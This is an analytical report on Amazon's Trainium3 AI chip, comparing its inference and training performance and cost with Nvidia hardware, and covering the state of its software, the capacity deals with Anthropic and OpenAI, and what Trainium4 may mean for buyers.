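| Tokens per second per user | Trainium3's lead per dollar | Implied throughput per chip (GB300 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 140 | 1.98× | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18× | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28× | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01× | 0.91 |

Trainium3 is ahead per chip at only one of the four speeds and about 10% behind at two. Nearly all of its advantage comes from its lower cost.

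This is still a good result, because Trainium3 roughly keeps up with a GB300, which has twice as much memory (288 GB). SemiAnalysis attributes this to how Amazon spreads a model's experts over many chips. Chen and colleagues also credit the chip's design, which they tested with UBenchX, a set of microbenchmarks that each measure how long one small operation takes.

UBenchX calculates how fast each part of the chip should be and then measures it. The tests cover the delay between the core's two SRAM buffers, the speed of exponentials, and the bandwidth and delay between chips in a rack. UBenchX attributes Trainium3's full memory bandwidth on small transfers to dedicated circuits that prepare the instructions for each copy. It also measures how close attention gets to peak speed with heads of different sizes (a head is one of the parallel parts of an attention layer). Head size matters because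 a head with 64 dimensions, for example, would fill only half of the 128 rows in the tensor engine's grid. Amazon's engineers explained the chip to the testers and helped validate the experiments, so UBenchX is not fully independent of Amazon.

### Why a customer may not see the same advantage

*GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* specifies that SemiAnalysis's dollar figures estimate what a very large cloud company pays to own the hardware. A customer instead pays Amazon's rental price, which includes whatever profit Amazon adds. Throughput per chip is 0.90 to 1.04 times that of a GB300, so Trainium3 saves a customer money on this workload only if its rental price per chip is below roughly 90 to 104% of the GB300's. At 60% of the GB300's price, a customer would get 1.5 to 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar. SemiAnalysis wrote both the benchmark and the cost model, and any error in its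 estimate of Amazon's costs directly affects the headline figure.

Trainium3 takes longer than Nvidia's GB300 to start answering. With each system at its peak performance, EconoTimes puts the 90th-percentile delay before the first token at 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 on the GB300, meaning that 10% of requests wait longer than that. At 250 tokens a second, the median answer of 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds to produce, so a request that waits 4.5 seconds for its first token spends more time waiting than producing the answer. One likely cause of the slower start is that 4-bit arithmetic speeds up prefill on Nvidia's chips but not on Trainium3. Chen and colleagues still rate Trainium3 as very competitive on total time per request, and they single out the delay before the first token as the thing to improve.

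Amazon submitted the result itself, and SemiAnalysis calls it an "official preview" that may change. Vendors tune their entries for this benchmark, and the ranking can shift within weeks. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) covered Google's entry in early November together with a counter-submission from Nvidia. Results also depend on software. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X running AMD's own serving program beat the GB300 on performance per dollar over part of the curve. A GB300 running vLLM may likewise perform worse than it could with other software.

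Trainium3 also trails Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Chen and colleagues place Trainium3 ahead of every accelerator except Vera Rubin at all speeds. Faisal reports that Nvidia's own entry delivers 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. NVIDIA (2026) says Vera Rubin leads in agentic inference on another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints.

Nvidia's marketing needs the same care as Amazon's. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claims that Vera Rubin cuts the cost of a token by up to 35 times compared with the GB300. The AgentX figures suggest a cut closer to seven times, since multiplying 3.3 by Trainium3's lead of 1.98 to 2.28 gives 6.5 to 7.5. Nvidia ran its own test in August, and "up to" refers to the most favorable point on the curve.

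### What Amazon's training figures mean

For training, the usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run puts to use. No run reaches 100%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Amazon gave Patel and colleagues its MFU figures for BF16 at the launch. Multiplying them by the chip's BF16 peak of 671 teraflops gives the useful speed:

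| Model and code | MFU | Useful teraflops per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, ordinary PyTorch | 43% | 289 |
| Mixture-of-experts, ordinary PyTorch | 20–30% | 134–201 |
| Dense, hand-written NKI | about 60% | about 403 |
| Mixture-of-experts, hand-written NKI | 40% or more | 268 or more |

PyTorch is the software most researchers use to write and train models. A team that uses it to train a dense model in BF16 gets 289 teraflops from a chip that Amazon advertises at 2,517, or about 11% of the advertised speed. The comparison is harsh because Amazon's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, but it is the relevant one for a team training in BF16.

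The gap between 43% and 60% would add about eight days to training a dense model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using a 64-chip UltraServer. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the data through the model and four to work out the adjustments, for a total of 4.8 × 10^22. The UltraServer would need about 30 days at 43% and 22 days at 60%. A company that trains one such model might accept the delay, but one that trains all year on thousands of chips can easily justify paying engineers to write NKI code.

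These are Amazon's own numbers from December 2025. Patel and colleagues expected ordinary PyTorch to catch up gradually with the hand-written code of the time, and hand-written code to keep improving as well. An MFU figure also depends on the peak rate used to calculate it. With the lower BF16 peak in AWS's NKI guide, about 630 teraflops, 43% would mean 271 teraflops instead of 289. Tokens per second is safer to compare because it doesn't depend on the assumed peak.

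### How mature the training software is

Software used to be the main reason to avoid Trainium for research. Amazon's older PyTorch integration, PyTorch/XLA, recorded a program's operations and compiled them together later. Researchers had to add markers to their training loops and replace PyTorch's standard tools for splitting work across chips with unfamiliar ones.

Amazon has since written a native version, TorchNeuron. It can run each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which makes mistakes much easier to find, and it supports PyTorch's standard tools. In theory, to run most programs written for Nvidia GPUs, you only need to replace "cuda" with "neuron" where the code names the device.

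Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that they used the software on Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks. They liked it and thought Amazon was moving in the right direction, but they ran into "a couple of bugs" and judged it "nowhere close" to the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has had far more outside developers. Amazon is trying to close the gap and runs automated tests on up to 80,000 processor cores.

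They rate Neuron Explorer above its Nvidia and AMD equivalents. It is a profiler, a program that records what each part of the chip is doing over time. An engineer can see when the tensor engine sits idle, click through to the line of NKI code responsible and read suggestions for fixing it. Patel and colleagues had already reported that Anthropic's performance engineers preferred it to Nvidia's profiler. It is most useful to people who write low-level code, so it does less for the researchers TorchNeuron is meant to attract.

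The launch version had gaps that a buyer should check. PyTorch's compiler couldn't handle loops or decisions that depend on the data, so it split such programs into pieces, which usually makes them slower. TorchAO, PyTorch's library for low-precision training, was not due on Trainium until about the second quarter of 2026. Without it, a PyTorch team would have trouble training in MXFP8, Trainium3's fastest format.

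### One chip that looks like four

At launch, the software presented each Trainium3 chip to the programmer as four separate devices. Each device had two of the chip's eight cores and 36 GB of its 144 GB of memory. An Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, appears as one device with 80 GB.

Having only 36 GB per device is a nuisance for researchers who run many small experiments. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, before counting the data that passes through the model. With 36 GB, a researcher can train a model of about 2 billion parameters on one device. The limit is about 5 billion on an H100 and could be 9 billion on a whole Trainium3 chip. Above the limit, the researcher has to split the model across devices. PyTorch has tools for this, but they add another layer of code that can go wrong, and it can be hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the idea or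 from the splitting.

Expert engineers prefer the small devices because they can control exactly how data moves between cores, which makes their code run faster. Patel and colleagues explain that combining all eight cores requires a compiler that limits unnecessary traffic between them. Such a compiler takes a long time to build, and Anthropic, Amazon's largest Trainium customer, didn't need it. Google's TPUs had a similar limitation until the fourth generation.

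Amazon planned to offer the whole chip, with its eight cores and 144 GB of memory, as one device by mid-2026. Tom's Hardware also describes a mode that joins four cores, which would give each device 72 GB. It is unclear whether the eight-core mode arrived on schedule, so a research team should try it on the current software before counting on 144 GB per device.

### Tests to run before committing

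For inference, a buyer should record a few days of real traffic, including the lengths of inputs and outputs and how much of each input repeats an earlier one. The AgentX code is open source, so the buyer's engineers can adapt it to replay that traffic. A company that summarizes new documents will have almost nothing in the cache and will depend much more on prefill than AgentX does, so Trainium3's results could be a lot worse.

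The buyer should then decide how fast each user needs answers and how long a user will wait for the first token, and compare chips only at settings that meet both limits. The cost of a million tokens is the hourly price of a chip divided by the millions of tokens it produces in an hour. For example, a hypothetical chip that costs $1.50 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second would produce 7.2 million tokens an hour, at about 21 cents per million. The buyer should use the price in the contract they are offered, and include Vera Rubin in the comparison if they can get it.

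A model that works well in Nvidia's 4-bit format may lose accuracy when a team converts it for Trainium3. The team should run the same questions on both chips and compare the quality of the answers before comparing prices.

A buyer will learn more about training from running a few hundred steps of its existing code than from any published MFU. It should change only the code it must, and record the hours spent on fixes and the tokens processed per second. It should also check that the model's error falls at the same rate as on its current hardware, because a numerical bug can ruin the model without affecting speed. A buyer that plans to use more than one UltraServer has to include at least two in the trial, to test the slower network between them.

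## Who gets Trainium3 capacity, and on what terms

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed up for gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and Amazon also uses the chips for its own AI service, Bedrock. Other customers compete for the remaining capacity.

### Anthropic, the main customer

Chen and Patel reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference, which answers customers' requests, and for the sampling stage of reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sampling produces the attempts, so it is a form of inference and depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

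That need influenced the hardware. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic takes part in all Trainium design decisions and in effect uses Annapurna as its own chip designer. Nvidia's GB200 had 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of Trainium2, but Trainium2 gave more bandwidth per dollar of total cost. The analysts also believe that Anthropic was heavily involved in the move to a switched network. Anthropic's engineers had early access to Trainium3. At the December 2025 launch, Anthropic's Jonathan Gray showed low-level programs that kept the chip's tensor engine 90% busy (*AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of the talk).

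Project Rainier, the cluster that Amazon and Anthropic launched together, runs on the older Trainium2 chip. In September 2025, Amazon was finishing three campuses with over 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to train Anthropic's models, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected the largest to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Trainium3 capacity is additional, so Rainier's million chips can't be used to estimate how many Trainium3 chips Amazon has installed.

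### The two large agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed new agreements with Amazon in 2026. The terms below come from announcements by Anthropic and Amazon, and OpenAI's start date comes from Amazon's first-quarter results.

| | Anthropic (April 2026) | OpenAI (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Up to 5 GW | About 2 GW |
| Spending on AWS | More than $100 billion over 10 years | $100 billion over 8 years, added to an earlier $38 billion |
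| Chips | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later ones | Trainium3 and Trainium4 |
| Timing | Nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026 | Begins to ramp up in 2027 |
| Amazon's investment in the company | $8 billion earlier, $5 billion at signing, up to $20 billion more | $15 billion at first, $35 billion more if OpenAI meets certain conditions |

The spending figures cover more than Trainium. Anthropic's figure also includes Graviton processors, and neither company has published how much will go to each chip. OpenAI's announcement (2026) confirms the 2 GW, and the company plans to use the capacity for its agent platform, Frontier, among other workloads.

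Amazon has invested or promised to invest up to $83 billion in these two companies, which have promised to spend more than $200 billion with Amazon. Some of Amazon's money may therefore come back to it as payment for Trainium. Amazon also profits when the companies become more valuable. Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments for the third quarter of 2025.

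But Amazon's investment could cover at most a third of the $100 billion, so Anthropic's demand is not just recycled investment. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $30 billion by April 2026. It also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it can compare Trainium with both. Its choice is good evidence that Trainium works for a company with expert engineers and a say in the design, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a company with neither.

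OpenAI's agreement is weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not yet run Trainium at that scale. Amazon's investment in OpenAI is also linked to the cloud agreement. Amazon's $35 billion commitment ends if the companies' collaboration agreement ends, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*.

### Bedrock and the smaller customers

Bedrock is the AWS service that lets customers use AI models from many companies without renting the hardware. Amazon wrote in the first half of 2026 that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium. According to Converge Digest, it was already serving production traffic on Trainium3 when the chip launched. Many companies therefore use Trainium without choosing it or needing to know how it works, and they save money from it only if Amazon lowers the price of the model they use.

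Bedrock needs more capacity every quarter. It processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Some of this demand overlaps with Anthropic's, since Anthropic plans to use part of its new capacity for Claude on Bedrock.

At the launch, AWS also named six customers that it said were cutting training and inference costs by up to 50%. They were Anthropic, the gene-editing company Metagenomi, the office-equipment maker Ricoh, and three smaller AI companies, Karakuri, NetoAI and Splash Music. These are testimonials, and the comparison behind them is vague:

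- **The six customers:** AWS gave one "up to" figure for the whole group, so only one of them need have saved 50%. The claim was about "using Trainium", not Trainium3 in particular, and it named no competing chip. Trainium3 only began shipping at the start of 2026, so most of the savings probably came from older Trainium chips.
- **Decart:** This video-generation company reported real-time video four times as fast at half the cost of GPUs. It didn't specify which GPUs. Amazon has since agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of Decart's technology and team, so Decart is no longer an independent witness.

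TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that engineers at the startup Reactor began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen was surprised by how quickly Trainium was improving. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

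### What an ordinary customer can get

A customer who wants to program the chip directly has to rent it from AWS, and much of the supply is already taken. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon said it had delivered 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and that Trainium2 was fully subscribed. A few months later, Trainium3 was "nearly fully-subscribed", and customers had reserved a large part of Trainium4. "Subscribed" means that customers have committed to the capacity, including any that Amazon hasn't yet installed.

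Supply has grown since then, because Trainium3 servers went into volume production around June. On Amazon's October earnings call, Jassy said that customers still take new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He could already see deals for hundreds of megawatts or more stretching into 2029. He also said Amazon was saving "a fair bit of capacity", which may help customers who can't sign contracts of that size.

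General availability doesn't guarantee that a customer can start a Trainium3 machine tomorrow in the region where its data is stored. Before spending engineering time on the chip, a customer should get a written answer from AWS on these points:

- which regions have Trainium3, and whether they have the 64-chip or the 144-chip UltraServer
- how many chips AWS can reserve, from what date, and for how long
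- the price per chip, and what AWS owes the customer if the capacity arrives late

Amazon estimates that Trainium3's price-performance is 30 to 40% better than Trainium2's. Each Trainium3 chip does 1.94 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so if Amazon means peak arithmetic per dollar, Trainium3 rents for about 1.4 to 1.5 times the price of Trainium2. Amazon also forecasts that Trainium will eventually save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and add several percentage points to its operating margin, compared with using other companies' chips for inference.

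Customers who can't get Trainium3 can rent Nvidia chips from AWS instead. AWS made Vera Rubin machines available on December 1, 2026. It plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*.

### Reading Amazon's sales figures

Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The rate was over $10 billion at the end of 2025, over $20 billion one quarter later and over $25 billion after the second quarter of 2026. The first figure covered Trainium and Graviton, while the second also included Nitro chips, so part of the apparent doubling comes from the change in definition. None of these figures gives Trainium's revenue alone.

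By spring 2026, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for most of that.

Amazon also said on the October call that commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. The two large agreements fall within that year and could explain much of the growth, so the figure is a poor measure of how many companies want the chip. Amazon said its chips had saved customers more than $2 billion in the quarter, but that total includes Graviton and depends on what Amazon assumes they would otherwise have paid.

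Jassy said AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year, counting all makes and not only Trainium. That is close to the 2.1 million AI chips that Amazon reported receiving in the 12 months to spring 2026, more than half of which were Trainium. Most of those Trainium chips must have been Trainium2, since Trainium3 had only just started shipping.

### Sales outside Amazon's cloud

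Amazon also plans to sell Trainium to companies that run their own data centers. Jassy first called this a "real chance" on the second-quarter call, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). By October it had become a plan, and *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We intend to do so late in 2027." Amazon has not named any customers or published prices or system specifications for these sales.

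TechSpot reports that Amazon will begin with ready-to-use systems rather than individual chips. Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium in data centers that AWS didn't build and with other companies' networking equipment. The tests are necessary because AWS designed Trainium for buildings, racks and networks that it controls. SemiAnalysis estimates the price of a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. At that price, the chips in a 144-chip UltraServer would cost $2.9 million to $3.6 million.

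It is still unclear which generation Amazon will sell. Xie and colleagues write that Jassy plans to sell Trainium3, but in the quoted statement he says only "Trainium". TechSpot expects both Trainium3 and Trainium4 to compete with Nvidia's chips. If Amazon starts with Trainium3 in late 2027, buyers will get a two-year-old design just as its successor arrives.

Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip group, told Bloomberg that the main challenge will be getting enough supply from TSMC. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so Amazon can order more only if TSMC has spare capacity. While supply is limited, selling Trainium chips to outside buyers leaves AWS with fewer to rent out.

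If each Trainium3 chip needed a kilowatt, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the 7 GW in the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements would power roughly 7 million chips. At its current rate, AWS would take about three years to install that many chips of all makes. The real number will be lower if later chips use more power, but outside buyers will still be competing with customers who reserved their capacity long before.

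### What Trainium4 means for a buyer today

Amazon expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers to enter production in the second half of 2027. When it announced the chip in December 2025, its goals were six times the compute and four times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3. In December 2026 it raised both. The new goals appear in Haranas and in 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026):

| | Trainium3 | Goal for Trainium4 | Implied figure |
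| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit arithmetic per chip | 2.52 petaflops | 10× | about 25 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4.9 TB/s | 5× | about 25 TB/s |
| Memory capacity per chip | 144 GB | 2× | 288 GB |
| Chips on one scale-up network | 144 | 8× | up to 1,152 |

智东西 reports that AI agents contributed to the design by running hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel and making an important training circuit 30% more efficient. The work took less than a week instead of months.

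The tenfold gain applies only to 4-bit arithmetic, a weakness of Trainium3, which runs it no faster than 8-bit. Introl's *Amazon Trainium and Inferentia* reports that the original goal for 8-bit arithmetic was only a threefold gain. Teams that train in 8-bit formats should therefore expect much less than a tenfold speedup.

Amazon also says Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient. If that means 4-bit arithmetic per watt, a chip with ten times the speed would draw five times the power. A customer with a fixed supply of electricity would then get only twice the arithmetic.

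Decode should improve the most with Trainium4. At 8 bits, Amazon's Ergo model needs eight Trainium3 chips, which take at least 1.4 milliseconds to read the weights for one token. It would fit on four Trainium4 chips, which would take under 0.6 milliseconds. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, Trainium4 would be the better deal if it rented for less than five times Trainium3's price per chip.

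A company with work to run in 2027 can't count on getting Trainium4 in time. Trainium3 took about six months to go from general availability to volume production, and a similar delay would push most Trainium4 supply into 2028. Large customers have already reserved much of that supply.

Contract length therefore matters more than the choice of chip generation. A one-year Trainium3 contract signed now would end about when the first Trainium4 systems arrive. A three-year contract could fix the price until the end of 2029, long after cheaper decode should be available. Anthropic's agreement covers several generations and includes an option on later ones. A smaller buyer that needs a long contract should ask for something similar, such as the right to move its remaining spending to Trainium4.
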